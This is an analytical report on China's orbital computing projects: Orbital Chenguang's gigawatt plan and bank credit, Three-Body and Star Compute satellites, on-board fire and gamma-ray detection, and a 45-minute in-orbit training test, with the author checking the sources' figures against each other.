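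Reports differ by a factor of a thousand on the power goal for 2035. Xinhua's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space* gives it as "exceeding one gigawatt" near the top and as a "megawatt-scale orbital data center" further down. The gigawatt figure is right. 杨 (2026) reports in *力箭一号送GPU上天、算力入轨 商业航天产业化持续提速* that the institute's own website gives it, and 上海证券报 also includes it in its description of the plan.

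The plan's other numbers also rule out a megawatt. Each data center would hold around a million processor cards. A gigawatt would give each card about 1,000 watts, which is normal for AI hardware, while a megawatt would give it only one watt. A megawatt would also be only five times the power planned for 2027.

The plan calls for several data centers of about 1 GW each, and China in Space mentions sixteen. Sixteen gigawatts would be four-fifths of the average power draw of all American data centers in 2023. Neither account makes clear how many the institute expects to finish by 2035.

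### Chenguang-1 has flown

A Lijian-1 rocket carried Chenguang-1 and four other satellites into orbit on July 24, 2026. The organizers had first planned to launch Chenguang-1 around the end of 2025 or early 2026, and then in the first half of 2026. Orbital Chenguang designed the satellite and another company, Spacety, built it, according to 付 (2026), in *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功*.

The satellite carries a small camera and a commercial server with eight AI processor cards. Cheng Bin, an engineer at Tsinghua University, told Beijing Daily in *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026) that the server could run common AI models for conversation and text, and could also work for other satellites. Zhang said at the 2025 conference, "Objectively speaking, its computing capacity is not large."

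The satellite's main purpose was to test new ways of generating power and shedding heat. Its concentrator solar cells use sunlight focused onto small areas, so they need less of the expensive cell material. To cool the server, it uses flexible radiator panels with graphene, a form of carbon that conducts heat very well. A large data center would need vast areas of solar and radiator panels, so making them lighter and cheaper matters more to the plan than the eight processors do.

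On November 27 the organizers announced that Chenguang-1 had finished its planned tests and would become a platform for other groups' experiments. TMTPost's *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线* (2026) reports the city's statement that the tests succeeded, but gives no measurements of the solar cells or the radiators. In July the institute had promised to publish test results at a suitable time. Until it does, outsiders can say that the satellite works, but they can't judge how much closer it has brought the larger design.

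The first stage has about a year left. Chenguang-1 supplies at most 3% of the 200 kilowatts planned for the end of 2027, and the group's next announced satellite is another test model. The organizers could still catch up by launching a few much larger satellites, but they have not reported building any.

Even 1,000 POPS would be small compared with computing capacity on the ground. Beijing added 22,000 petaFLOPS of AI computing in the first half of 2026, according to Beijing Daily, and the difference in units probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

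### What the $8.4 billion is

In April, Orbital Chenguang announced 57.7 billion yuan (about $8.4 billion) in credit from 12 banks, including the Bank of China, the Agricultural Bank of China and the Bank of Beijing. Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) called the sum "financing commitments" and then "funding." 上海证券报 reported more precisely that the company had signed strategic credit agreements with the banks or obtained letters of intent. The newspaper gives no breakdown of the total between the two, and a letter of intent commits a bank to less than a signed agreement does.

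A credit line sets the most a company can borrow. The company normally has to apply for each loan, and the bank can examine the project and ask for security before paying out. The company then has to repay the money with interest. This makes credit hard to use for a company that is still testing its technology. It has little income to repay a loan with, and a satellite is poor security because the bank cannot retrieve it from orbit.

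The first loans for a constellation can be much smaller than the announced credit. In September two companies, 地卫二 and 东方星链, announced 10 billion yuan of strategic credit for a separate network of more than 1,000 satellites. 胡 (2026), in *两大银行百亿元“陪跑”，助力企业将超千颗计算卫星送上天*, reports that the first installment is 1 billion yuan. Orbital Chenguang's announcement, as reported, does not specify a first installment or an amount already borrowed.

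Many of the 12 banks have state owners, and their decision to sign credit agreements suggests they expect official support for the project to last. If the test satellites do well, the company could raise money for mass production faster than a startup without such agreements.

Money from investors is firmer, because the company does not have to pay it back. Orbital Chenguang announced three funding rounds in three months:

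- In April, eight investment firms took part, including Haisong Capital and an arm of the broker China Securities.
- In late May, the money came from public funds in Beijing, among them the city's funds for AI and for commercial spaceflight.
- In June, the investors included the venture fund of the internet company Baidu.

The company did not disclose the size of the April round, according to China in Space, and 上海证券报 names the investors in the other two without giving amounts. The best figure for money already provided is an older one from China in Space, which reports that the Astro-future Institute had received at least 140 million yuan (about $20 million) from the computer maker Lenovo and the city. The credit lines are about 400 times as large. Other startups in the field also work with much smaller sums, such as Shanghai Bailing Aerospace, which raised tens of millions of yuan for a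 computing platform of about 100 kilowatts.

The city is paying partly to support local industry. Its science and technology commission told Beijing Daily that data centers in space could link reusable rockets and satellite data services into a new supply chain. Beijing has companies in all of these businesses, so it could gain from the orders even if computing in orbit never became cheaper than on the ground.

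CAICT expects China's space computing industry to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030, according to a preliminary estimate reported by CCPIT. CAICT is not a neutral observer, since it set up one of the two committees that promote the industry.

Stock markets may become another source of money. In spring 2026, GalaxySpace filed for the guidance that Chinese companies must complete before listing, according to Global Times' *Chinese private space company GalaxySpace files for A-share IPO counseling* (2026). Computing is only part of its business, so new shareholders would mainly fund its other satellites.

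## Is the aim to replace data centers on the ground?

Most Chinese projects don't aim to replace data centers on the ground. Most of the Chinese experts who have discussed the purpose of space computing want it mainly for processing data that satellites collect themselves. They see a satellite that spots forest fires as a useful product, though it would be only an early test for someone who wants to relieve data centers on the ground. Orbital Chenguang hopes to make space a main place for computing by 2035, and some scientists hope for even more.

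### Relief for data centers on Earth

When the Center opened, Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, argued that computing in orbit could ease the pressure on data centers on the ground. Wang told Zhang and Li that limits on land, energy and cooling are tightening for AI on the ground, and that solar power and the cold of space could make cloud and AI services cheaper. Jiang presents the E-Town institute as an attempt to get around energy bottlenecks. That motive may be the newspaper's own interpretation, because the official notice Jiang cites lists only research topics and a pilot satellite.

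Zheng Wen, of a satellite institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has the largest vision. According to the state broadcaster's report *中国科学家为何要把算力“打”上天？* (2026), Zheng imagines a spacecraft 4,000 meters long and wide that would offer "unlimited" computing to everyone. If solar panels covered the whole square and produced the 300 watts per square meter that Turyshev assumes, they would generate 4.8 gigawatts, about a quarter of what American data centers drew on average in 2023. Zheng also says that nobody has yet done large-scale computing in space because of heat and radiation.

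Comospace, a startup led by Liu Yaoqi of the Academy's computing institute, plans both a system of "hundreds of megawatts" and smaller computing nodes spread over a constellation, according to Global Times' *Space-based computing could help equalize global access to computing power* (2026).

### The case for processing data where it starts

Chen, Song and Zhang (2026) make the most detailed argument against replacement, in *Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power*, an article in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They write that the core value of space computing "does not lie in replacing ground data centers." They see that value in serving places without network coverage, processing data that satellites can't send down fast enough, and handling urgent tasks.

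Chen, Song and Zhang expect more than 2,300 Earth-observation satellites by 2032, producing 230 petabytes of data a day (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). They say that about 90% of raw satellite data already loses its value because it doesn't reach the ground in time. A satellite in low Earth orbit passes over a ground station in a few minutes. If computers on the ground can't analyze the data and send back a command during that pass, the next chance may come hours later. A bigger data center on the ground would not shorten this wait, which depends on the orbit and the radio link.

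The same reasoning applies to polar regions, oceans and deserts, where people and sensors often have no network, and to disaster areas where the network has failed. Chen, Song and Zhang expect data centers on the ground to keep their cost advantage where coverage is good and users can wait.

This reasoning is sound, but some of the numbers are doubtful. The article puts the signal delay at several hundred milliseconds, although a signal needs only a few to reach a satellite in low orbit and return. The bigger problem is the long wait for the satellite's next pass. In 杨洁 (2025), *从“天数地算”到“天数天算”*, the satellite executive Zhao Kuibo makes a weaker claim about the 90% figure, saying that more than 90% of images are not usable immediately after the satellite takes them. An image that arrives too late to help fight a fire can still help to update a map.

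Better links could also solve part of the problem without any AI in orbit. A satellite with a laser link can pass its raw images to another satellite that is above a ground station at that moment.

Chen, Song and Zhang do not reject large orbital data centers either, but see them as an addition to those on the ground. The top level of their proposed system is a central cloud in orbit that trains large models, and they consider the plan for a gigawatt in the dawn-dusk orbit a strength of the Chinese effort.

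Xie Ying is more skeptical, arguing in *太空算力无需复刻马斯克* (2026) that SpaceX's plan depends on cheap reusable rockets, powerful chips for space and the Starlink network. China has nothing comparable yet, Xie argues, so copying the plan now would waste a great deal of money. Until 2028, Xie would put small AI processors on communications, navigation and Earth-observation satellites, and build no satellites just for computing. After 2030, China could add a modest number of dedicated computing satellites to serve oceans, deserts and polar regions. Training large models would stay on the ground.

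The industry has not waited for that sequence. Chenguang-1, which tests technology for a large orbital data center, reached orbit 18 days after Xie's article appeared. Two weeks after the city presented that project, *Is it trustworthy to use large-scale AI computing power in space?* (2025), in the Chinese trade publication Communication World, had already questioned whether it was feasible.

### How a satellite could report a forest fire

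Processing images on board can save hours when a satellite is looking for a forest fire. Suppose it photographs an area of 50 by 50 km in four color and infrared bands, with pixels one meter wide. At two bytes per band, the image takes up 20 gigabytes. The 220-megabit-per-second radio link that Wang and colleagues use as an example would need about 12 minutes to send it. Zhao says that a satellite typically gets four to eight passes a day of five to ten minutes each. Sending the image would therefore take at least two passes, which are three to six hours apart on average, before a computer on the ground could start to look for the fire.

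A satellite with its own AI chip can do that work before it reaches a ground station. Its software lines up the image with a map, and a neural network looks for smoke and unusually hot pixels. The software then has to rule out false alarms, such as hot metal roofs and sunlight glinting off water. If it still detects a fire, the satellite sends the fire's coordinates, and perhaps a small picture so a person can check.

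| What the satellite sends | Size | Time at 220 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 20 gigabytes | 12 minutes |
| Picture of 1 by 1 km around the fire | 8 megabytes | 0.3 seconds |
| Coordinates, time and estimated size | about 1 kilobyte | less than a millisecond |

The short message can also travel over a slow link through a communications satellite. Much of the time saved comes from this relay, because without it the satellite would still have to wait for its next pass over a ground station, which could take hours. Wang Peng's claim that space computing cuts disaster response from hours to minutes therefore depends on the relay as well as the AI.

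A satellite also has to be overhead soon after the fire starts. Weather satellites in geostationary orbit watch the same area all the time and already detect large fires, but their images are much coarser. On-board processing in low orbit would help most with fires that are still small.

Forecasts of the total amount of data vary greatly. Li Chao, an engineer at Zhejiang Lab, says in China Daily's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) that one Earth-observation satellite can produce 0.1 petabytes (100 terabytes) a day, and the forecast by Chen, Song and Zhang implies the same average. That is 50 to 100 times the one to two terabytes that Wang and colleagues give for a high-resolution satellite.

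The lower figure, one to two terabytes, fits better with the claim that 90% of the data comes down too late. With 20 to 80 minutes of contact a day, the 220-megabit link can carry about 2% to 13% of that amount, but at most 0.13% of 0.1 petabytes.

Li also estimates that processing 300 petabytes a day, the expected output of all Earth-observation satellites in 2032, would take about 100,000 servers on the ground. Those servers would draw 100 megawatts if each used one kilowatt, or a gigawatt if they were packed with AI chips. Satellite images alone would occupy at most about one of Orbital Chenguang's planned data centers. Running several would require work sent up from Earth.

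### Who else would use it?

Chinese companies mention disaster agencies more often than any other customers. In Zhang Yushuo's *Are Orbiting AI Data Centers China's Next Commercial Space Opportunity?* (2026), Xie Hongjun of the rocket maker i-Space describes a radar satellite that would analyze terrain changes on board. It could warn of a landslide hours earlier than a satellite that first sends raw data to the ground.

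A planned network called Xingshu is meant for a broader range of customers. Ling (2026), in *China targets new space-based computing network*, reports that Fudan University and a Shanghai company want to launch about 1,000 satellites and rent out computing by the hour to governments, researchers and companies. The satellites would also monitor ports, inspect power grids and help forecast the weather. Most of this work uses images from orbit. But the intended customers also include financial companies, and much of their data is already on the ground.

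Liu of Comospace also argues that computing satellites could bring AI to countries and regions without data centers, for example for health care and education in remote places. But a remote clinic mainly needs a connection. If it can connect to a computing satellite, it could usually reach a distant data center on the ground through a communications satellite instead, and the added fraction of a second would hardly matter for a medical question.

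It is also unclear who would pay. Li Ye, who heads the office of an industry association in Shanghai, told Zhang Yushuo's roundtable that this is the biggest question. Li doubts that satellite operators can simply charge by the token, because jobs in orbit range from short bursts to very long tasks. Li would extend China's "computing vouchers," which subsidize AI computing on the ground, to the early years of computing in space.

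### Does China need electricity from orbit?

China's computing will need a lot more electricity, but orbital data centers would supply very little of it. Official forecasts cited by Zhang and Li put computing's electricity use at about 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, around 6% of the country's total, with growth of more than 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year until then.

The official figure of 800 billion may count other equipment besides data centers, such as telecom networks, or rest on a higher forecast than the International Energy Agency's. 刘晓洁 (2026), in *让算力在太空跑起来？*, cites the agency's forecast of 945 billion for all the world's data centers in 2030, and China is unlikely to account for 85% of that.

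One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. That is 1.1% of the 800 billion kilowatt-hours forecast for China's computing in 2030, and less than 0.1% of the forecast for all uses. If Orbital Chenguang reached its first gigawatt, it would offset about one month of growth in China's electricity use for computing. Covering the full computing forecast would take 91 gigawatts in orbit.

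China adds far more than that on the ground. Its National Energy Administration counted about 277 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2024. Night, clouds and the low winter sun limit panels on the ground to an average of about 14% of their rated output, but the panels added that year still generate around 330 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At that pace, China installs the equivalent of a one-gigawatt orbital power supply about every ten days.

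But national totals can hide local shortages. Li notes that Shanghai has little renewable energy of its own, which limits its data centers. Solar panels also produce no power at night, so a data center that depends on them needs batteries or a strong grid.

A cheaper remedy is to build data centers where the power is. InternetUA's *SpaceX хоче перенести центри ШІ в космос* (2026) describes a new AI campus in Inner Mongolia, where the energy company Envision has opened a first phase of 120 megawatts, 20,000 times the maximum power of Chenguang-1. About 80% of the electricity is supposed to come directly from nearby wind farms. Envision wants to expand the campus to more than two gigawatts, and to have up to five gigawatts of AI data centers in deserts by 2030. These sites suit training large models, which can be done far from the models' users.

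The American argument that orbit avoids long waits for a grid connection is therefore weaker in China. The argument about price is also weaker, at least for now. 虎嗅网's *免费能源的代价，太空算力基础设施成本是地面17倍* (2026) cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that, with current technology, computing in orbit costs 4.4 times as much as on the ground.

### Why go to orbit anyway?

Li's first reason is competition for places in orbit. Li estimates that low Earth orbit has only about 100,000 usable positions, of which Starlink already fills more than 10,000 and China only hundreds. Countries get positions first come, first served, so launching early has value even before the satellites earn money.

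The limit of 100,000 is debatable. Companies and governments plan to put about 1.7 million satellites in low orbit, according to *看懂太空算力，这一篇就够啦* (小枣君, 2026). Radio frequencies are a firmer reason to hurry, because international rules generally require newer systems to avoid interfering with those registered earlier. But communications satellites can secure frequencies just as well as computing satellites.

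Chinese authors also value independence and backup capacity. Chen, Song and Zhang want a supply chain that China controls, and 小枣君 suggests that satellites could take over urgent work if a disaster or war disabled data centers on the ground. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia study, also lists physical separation from other data centers as an advantage.

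Computers in orbit would be safe from floods and power cuts on the ground but vulnerable in a war between space powers. ANI's *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026) summarizes a US Defense Intelligence Agency report on the missiles, lasers and jammers that China has developed for use against satellites. An orbital data center with square kilometers of panels would be an easy target for an enemy with similar weapons.

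Another motive is industrial policy. Chen, Song and Zhang argue that SpaceX could improve its rockets so quickly because Starlink gave it a steady reason to launch. They want China to find similar sources of steady demand, and suggest defense remote sensing, polar monitoring and 6G satellites. Computing satellites would then help pay for the development of cheaper rockets, but launching many of these satellites becomes affordable only once rockets are cheap. The first customers, such as the armed forces, therefore have to be willing to pay high prices.

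Worry about SpaceX is another motive. Fortune (2025) reports that professors at China's National University of Defense Technology expressed concern about Starlink in a 2023 paper, and that some American allies also hesitate to depend on SpaceX. If Musk is right about computing in orbit, a country with no experience in it would be years behind. A few test satellites would reduce that risk at little cost, even if the Chinese government thinks he is probably wrong.

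Other countries have similar worries about China. MERICS, a German research institute, wants Europe to offer its own satellite internet before more countries depend on Chinese networks.

### Military uses

Several Chinese authors include defense among the uses of space computing. Chen, Song and Zhang name defense remote sensing as an early source of demand and note that the US military has used Starlink for communications in Ukraine. Xie Ying lists border surveillance from air and space alongside ocean monitoring and disaster response.

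The DIA report documents the satellites that could supply the data. China had more than 510 satellites for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance in mid-2026, three times as many as in 2018. Many belong to civilian or commercial programs, but the agency says the military can use their data too. It also says the system can help track and target American and allied forces, and that China's low-orbit satellites can photograph any place on Earth within 30 minutes. The DIA is part of the Pentagon and has reason to stress the threat.

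These figures describe satellites that collect data, but don't show how many can analyze it on board. On-board analysis still has clear military value, because the technology is almost the same as for detecting forest fires. 凤凰网's *太空算力：当AI竞争开始延伸到地球之外* (2026) calls on-board filtering the most realistic use of space computing, and gives fires and unusual ships as examples. A satellite that can receive new software could switch between them if its camera suits both.

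Getting images quickly matters even more for ships than for fires, because ships move. A warship traveling at 30 knots covers only about 9 km in ten minutes but more than 300 km in six hours, so an image that arrives six hours late is little help in locating it.

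## What have Chinese computing satellites done in orbit?

Chinese computing satellites have detected a fire, sorted flashes of gamma rays from deep space and run language models. In November 2026, test results from CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, confirmed that one satellite had also trained a model for 45 minutes. Together, the Chinese AI satellites with published ratings have about a sixth of the computing power of one modern rack of AI servers on the ground.

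### Tiansuan, a shared laboratory

BUPT's Tiansuan dates from 2021, and Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026) calls it the world's first space computing constellation. It serves mainly as a laboratory for groups without their own satellites. Xinhua reports that more than 60 institutions have run tests on it.

In August 2026, BUPT opened a computing cloud for regular experiments that automates this work, from uploading a program to returning the results. Global Times' *World’s first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service* (2026) describes three linked platforms for the satellites, the ground stations and operations. Engineers have less to arrange by hand, so users can repeat experiments more easily.

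Users have tried 6G communications, distributed storage (spreading files over several computers) and large-scale data processing in orbit. Both news reports are good evidence that the service works, but they don't show how much it can do. They give the number of users or jobs, but not the results of any experiment or the constellation's total computing power.

Sources disagree on the number of Tiansuan satellites. Ling counted eight in late July, out of 300 planned, while Xinhua gave 16 on September 1. Neither Xinhua nor Global Times mentions a launch in those five weeks that would account for the other eight. The number of ground stations also grew quickly, from four at the end of June to seven. The higher figures may therefore include satellites and stations belonging to partners that have joined the cloud. Until BUPT publishes a list, eight is the safer number for Tiansuan's own satellites.

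### Twelve satellites in one orbit

On May 14, 2025, a Long March 2D rocket launched 12 computing satellites from Jiuquan in northwestern China. ADA Space built them, and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, led the work on the computing technology.

The most powerful of the 12 satellites performs 744 TOPS, according to *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (戴, 2026). ADA Space's draft listing document, published by HKEXnews, gives a total of up to 5 POPS, or an average of up to about 420 TOPS per satellite. China Daily gives the same total as 5 quadrillion floating-point operations per second, but that is probably a loose translation, since the other sources use TOPS and POPS.

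The satellites are supposed to share work over laser links of 100 gigabits per second, according to China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities*. All 12 fly in the same orbital plane, which makes the links easier to maintain because neighbors stay at a nearly constant distance from each other.

eHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* reports that the lab had connected six of the 12 satellites after almost nine months of testing. By June 2026, *建在太空的人工智能基础设施* (2026) described the constellation as the first of its kind to link a whole orbital plane, which would mean all 12 satellites can exchange data, directly or through their neighbors.

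### What have the Three-Body satellites found?

Zhejiang Lab calls its constellation Three-Body, after the physics problem of predicting how three objects move under each other's gravity. Its satellites carried 10 AI models in February 2026 and 20 in July. The largest include one for satellite images and one for astronomy, each with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

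*三体计算星座：让算力乘着卫星上天* (蒋, 宁 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fire detection took place on November 12, 2025. During routine photography of northwestern China, a model detected a fire and marked the extent of the flames and smoke. According to 戴, it also classified the fire as probably burning straw. Nobody had told the satellite to look for a fire there, which makes the result more impressive than a staged test. But one success isn't enough to estimate how often the model misses fires or raises false alarms, and neither account reports how long the alert took to reach the ground.

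The same month, the image model surveyed 189 square kilometers in the northwest and identified stadiums and bridges under heavy snow. That area is equivalent to a square less than 14 km on a side, a small part of what an Earth-observation satellite can photograph in one pass.

A test on February 6, 2026, came closer to a data center made of many satellites. Three satellites worked together to map water, some of it frozen over. They collected and processed data, passed it from one satellite to another, ran a model on it and sent the result to Earth. This is much easier than splitting one large AI model across several satellites, because the satellites only have to pass data between steps, while a split model has to exchange data for every token it generates.

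The most useful results so far may be in astronomy. Two of the satellites carry cosmic X-ray detectors to look for gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes from collapsing stars and colliding neutron stars. Many last only seconds. Other telescopes have to turn toward a burst quickly to study its fading afterglow.

An onboard model now determines within seconds whether a signal is a burst, which used to take hours. 戴 also reports that the satellites send down tens of kilobytes a day instead of several hundred megabytes, a roughly 10,000-fold reduction.

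The lab says the model is 99% accurate. This figure is hard to judge without the number of signals and the share that were real bursts. If only one signal in 100 were a burst, a program that always answered "no" would also be 99% accurate. Astronomers would need to know how many real bursts the model misses and how often it raises a false alarm.

On July 24, 2026, the rocket that carried Chenguang-1 also launched two more satellites for Three-Body. One has a graphics processor from the Chinese company MetaX and a model that helps manage the satellite. If clouds spoil a picture, for example, the model can stop the task and reschedule it.

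The other satellite runs weather models. 汪 (2026), in *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*, explains that conventional forecasts come out four times a day, while this satellite could in theory send down a new one on every pass over China. The lab has not yet reported how accurate these forecasts are. 汪 also quotes an executive of one of the companies behind the first satellite, who said the mission had verified the Chinese processor's reliability in orbit. The article appeared on the day of the launch, too early to know how well the chip withstands radiation.

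Wang Jian, the lab's director, sees no need to decide yet what the constellation is for. He compares it to electricity, whose inventors could not foresee washing machines and refrigerators. That is a reasonable defense of a research project, but a weak reason to pay for 1,000 satellites. So far the project has mostly produced successful demonstrations. These accounts include no paying customer and no agency that relies on its alerts.

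### Language models in orbit

In November 2025, ADA Space announced that it had run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its satellites. Zheng (2026), in *Chinese aerospace firm unveils massive space computing plan*, calls this the first successful deployment of a general-purpose language model in orbit. Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, so the name alone does not show how demanding the test was.

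In April 2026, the company reported a test in which models on satellites controlled AI agents on the ground, which are programs or robots that carry out tasks on their own. Deng said the system passed 19 technical tests by CAICT.

According to China in Space, the company first trained a language model in orbit in September 2024, on an earlier demonstration satellite. That would be more than a year before the American startup Starcloud did the same. The evidence is thin, however, because the headlines China in Space cites mention only "tests" of large models, which could mean running a finished model rather than training one.

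Like ADA Space, the Chinese University of Hong Kong has put a language model into orbit. Its satellite CUHK-1 runs a version of DeepSeek. The satellite's chief designer, Ma Peifeng, said the team had to slim down the model because of the limited computing power on board.

### Why do the same satellites count twice?

The 12 satellites from 2025 are part of two planned networks: Zhejiang Lab's Three-Body, with about 1,000 satellites, and ADA Space's Star Compute, with 2,800. Zhejiang Lab develops computing technology and models but doesn't build or own satellites, and relies on companies and universities for the rest. The lab therefore counts the 12 as the start of its network, while ADA Space counts them as the first group of its own.

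The two organizations also describe different purposes. In China in Space's *Chinese Firms Announce Space Access Initiative, Detail Computing Constellation*, researchers from the lab say that Three-Body should process data from scientific and monitoring satellites that collect too much to send down. Ma reports in *China firm outlines plan for space-based computing network for AI agents* that ADA Space wants to serve AI agents, including self-driving vehicles, drones and robots. The same hardware can serve both purposes, since a satellite with AI chips can process pictures and run a language model.

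Many reports wrongly merge the two plans. Live Science's *China is building a constellation of AI supercomputers in space* describes a fleet of 2,800 satellites that would form Three-Body, and China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites* describes both organizations as working toward 2,800. Adding the two plans together to get 3,800 satellites would be just as wrong, because they already share satellites and may share more.

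Reports also differ by a factor of 100 on the computing power of the finished Three-Body system. Xinhua and eHangzhou give 100 quintillion (10^20) operations per second. China Daily (2025), citing Wang Jian, gives 1,000 POPS, which is one quintillion (10^18).

The lower figure is correct. 戴 gives it both as 1,000 POPS and in Chinese as 百亿亿, which means 100 times 100 million times 100 million, or 10^18. The higher figure probably comes from a translator who kept the "hundred" but rendered 亿亿, which is 10 quadrillion, as "quintillion". The lower figure also fits the hardware better. It would require 1 POPS per satellite, a little over twice the average of the first 12, while the higher figure would require 100.

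Three-Body is behind schedule. Wang told Global Times that the lab would work with satellite companies to deploy more than 50 computing satellites in 2026. The July launch added two. Even with ADA Space's eight satellites from October, the year's total would be only ten. The lab's next targets are about 100 satellites by 2027 and 1,000 by 2032.

### Training a model for 45 minutes

ADA Space launched eight more computing satellites on October 14, 2026. It planned to use them to train AI models in orbit, build a fast laser network and test a liquid cooling system of about 10 kilowatts with large fold-out radiators. Six weeks later, CAICT published the first results, which covered training and cooling.

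A satellite named Libra drew most of the attention. It is rated at 32 petaFLOPS at 8-bit precision, which ADA Space calls the highest of any single satellite in orbit. The company says Star Compute's total computing power is nearly 50 POPS, according to ACN Newswire's *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026).

Libra accounts for almost two-thirds of this total, and the first 12 satellites add 5 POPS. Most of the rest probably comes from six payloads, at about 2 petaFLOPS each, that the Shanghai company Oriental Tiansuan placed on ADA Space's satellites. The three add up to 49, which matches "nearly 50". If this is how ADA Space reached its total, the six payloads are also counted twice, because Oriental Tiansuan considers them the start of its own Pearl constellation.

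Libra trained a model in orbit for 45 minutes and 33 seconds without a break. In each training cycle, the model makes a prediction and the software measures its error. The software then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. The error fell steadily as Libra repeated this cycle.

The run was "full-parameter", meaning it could change every parameter in the model. 界面新闻's *中国信通院发布国星宇航“星算”计划最新测试数据* (2026) notes that earlier work in orbit mostly ran finished models or made light adjustments to them. Full training needs far more memory. With the usual methods, a 32-billion-parameter model needs around 500 gigabytes during training, but only about 32 gigabytes when it runs at 8-bit precision.

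Qwen3-32B, a model of that size, also passed training and inference tests on Libra. It may have been the model used in the 45-minute run, but 智通财经's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026) lists the two results separately and does not name the model in that run.

Even if the model was Qwen3-32B, 45 minutes is only enough time to adjust an existing model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model of this size needs about 192 billion operations per token. At its full rated speed, Libra could process about 167,000 tokens per second, or 455 million in the whole run. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which would take Libra almost seven years nonstop at that speed, and real training rarely reaches half the rated speed.

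Short training runs in orbit could still be useful. A satellite could use pictures it has just taken to adapt its model to a new camera or an unfamiliar landscape, without first sending them all to the ground.

CAICT also reported that the cooling system worked normally and can support continuous operation of computers of about 10 kilowatts. *Proyecto chino “Cómputo Estelar” completa pruebas de entrenamiento de modelos de IA* (Deng and Li, 2026) compares Libra's long run with Google's prototype AI chip in orbit. Libra ran three times as long as Google's chip, which could run for only about 15 minutes at a time because of heat. But duration is a poor measure of computing, because a weaker or better-cooled chip can run longer while doing less work.

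The published results leave out the most useful numbers, which are the speed Libra sustained during training, the power it drew and the temperature of its chips. 界面新闻 writes that the tests help to separate computing power "on paper" from what is usable in orbit, but the 32 petaFLOPS figure is a rated speed rather than one measured in orbit.

The run also lasted only about half of a typical 95-minute low orbit. It could have taken place entirely in sunlight, so it does not show that Libra can keep training on batteries in Earth's shadow. The November reports contain no test results for the laser links.

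CAICT is more independent than ADA Space, though not neutral. It concluded only that the approach is "initially feasible" and that the data can help engineers develop it further. The claims of world records come from ADA Space, whose shares trade in Hong Kong.

The plans for Star Compute require more powerful satellites, especially for training. Xinhua reports a goal of 100,000 petaFLOPS for inference and 1 million for training. The 2,400 inference satellites would need to average about 42 petaFLOPS each, slightly above Libra's rating. The 400 training satellites would need to average 2,500 petaFLOPS each, about 78 times Libra's rating.

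### The "space-based cloud" satellites of November 29

On November 29, 2026, a Long March 6C rocket launched four satellites from Taiyuan in northern China. Xiong (2026), in *China launches four new satellites into space*, describes two of them only as "space-based cloud technology verification satellites." 宋 (2026), in *天基云技术验证01、02卫星成功发射*, explains that these two belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and are the first of a planned series.

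The academy wants satellites to work like a cloud service on the ground, where users ask for a result and don't need to know which machine produces it. The two satellites will connect to each other and test such a service for disaster relief and farm monitoring. The academy's Aerospace Information Research Institute leads the project, and its microsatellite institute in Shanghai built the spacecraft. 宋's report doesn't state the satellites' computing power. They launched less than a week ago, and there are no results yet.

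The other two satellites, AIRSAT 12 and 13, also carry AI computers. GalaxySpace built them, and each has more than 200 TOPS of computing power, according to 付 and 张 (2026), in *长六丙火箭一箭四星发射成功*. Their radar works at night and through clouds, but radar echoes need a lot of processing to become an image. The satellites can do this processing on board, pick out the important features and compress the result.

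The name "space-based cloud" can be confusing because GalaxySpace had already used it for a different pair of satellites. Xinhua's *China launches 7 new satellites* (2026) reports that two of the company's radar satellites, Zhongke 14 and 15, were launched on August 25 with "space-based cloud payloads." Zhongke is the Chinese name of the AIRSAT series, so these two belong with AIRSAT 12 and 13, not to the academy's new series.

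Universities are also launching computing satellites. On November 7, the North University of China in Shanxi province launched one that analyzes and filters its own pictures. ChinaTechNews' *China Advances Orbital Intelligence with Dual Launches of Defense and Edge Computing* (2026) calls the satellite's computer a supercomputer but does not give its speed. The university plans to follow the satellite with a network named Taihang.

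### How much is in orbit?

The table compares the plans with the satellites in orbit in early December 2026. It includes Fudan University's rental network, Xingshu, which is still a plan.

| Program | Planned satellites | Launched | Computing power in orbit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiansuan | 300 | 8 or 16 | No total published | Ling; Xinhua |
| Three-Body | about 1,000 by 2032 | 14 | 5 POPS for the first 12 | 戴; China Daily |
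| Star Compute | 2,800 by 2035 | 20, including 12 of Three-Body's | nearly 50 POPS | Deng; ACN Newswire |
| Academy of Sciences' space-based cloud | No total published | 2 | No total published | 宋 |
| Xingshu | about 1,000 | 0 | None | Ling |

These programs have launched between 32 and 40 satellites, counting shared ones once. That is at most 1% of the total they plan, even if every future Three-Body satellite also counts toward Star Compute.

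A single rack of AI servers on the ground has far more computing power than all the Chinese computing satellites with published ratings combined. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 AI chips, draws about 120 kilowatts and is rated at 360 petaFLOPS at 8-bit precision. Star Compute's total is about 14% of that. Adding Chenguang-1, which is rated at 25 POPS at 4-bit precision, or roughly half that at 8-bit, brings the share to about 17%. The radar satellites barely change that share.

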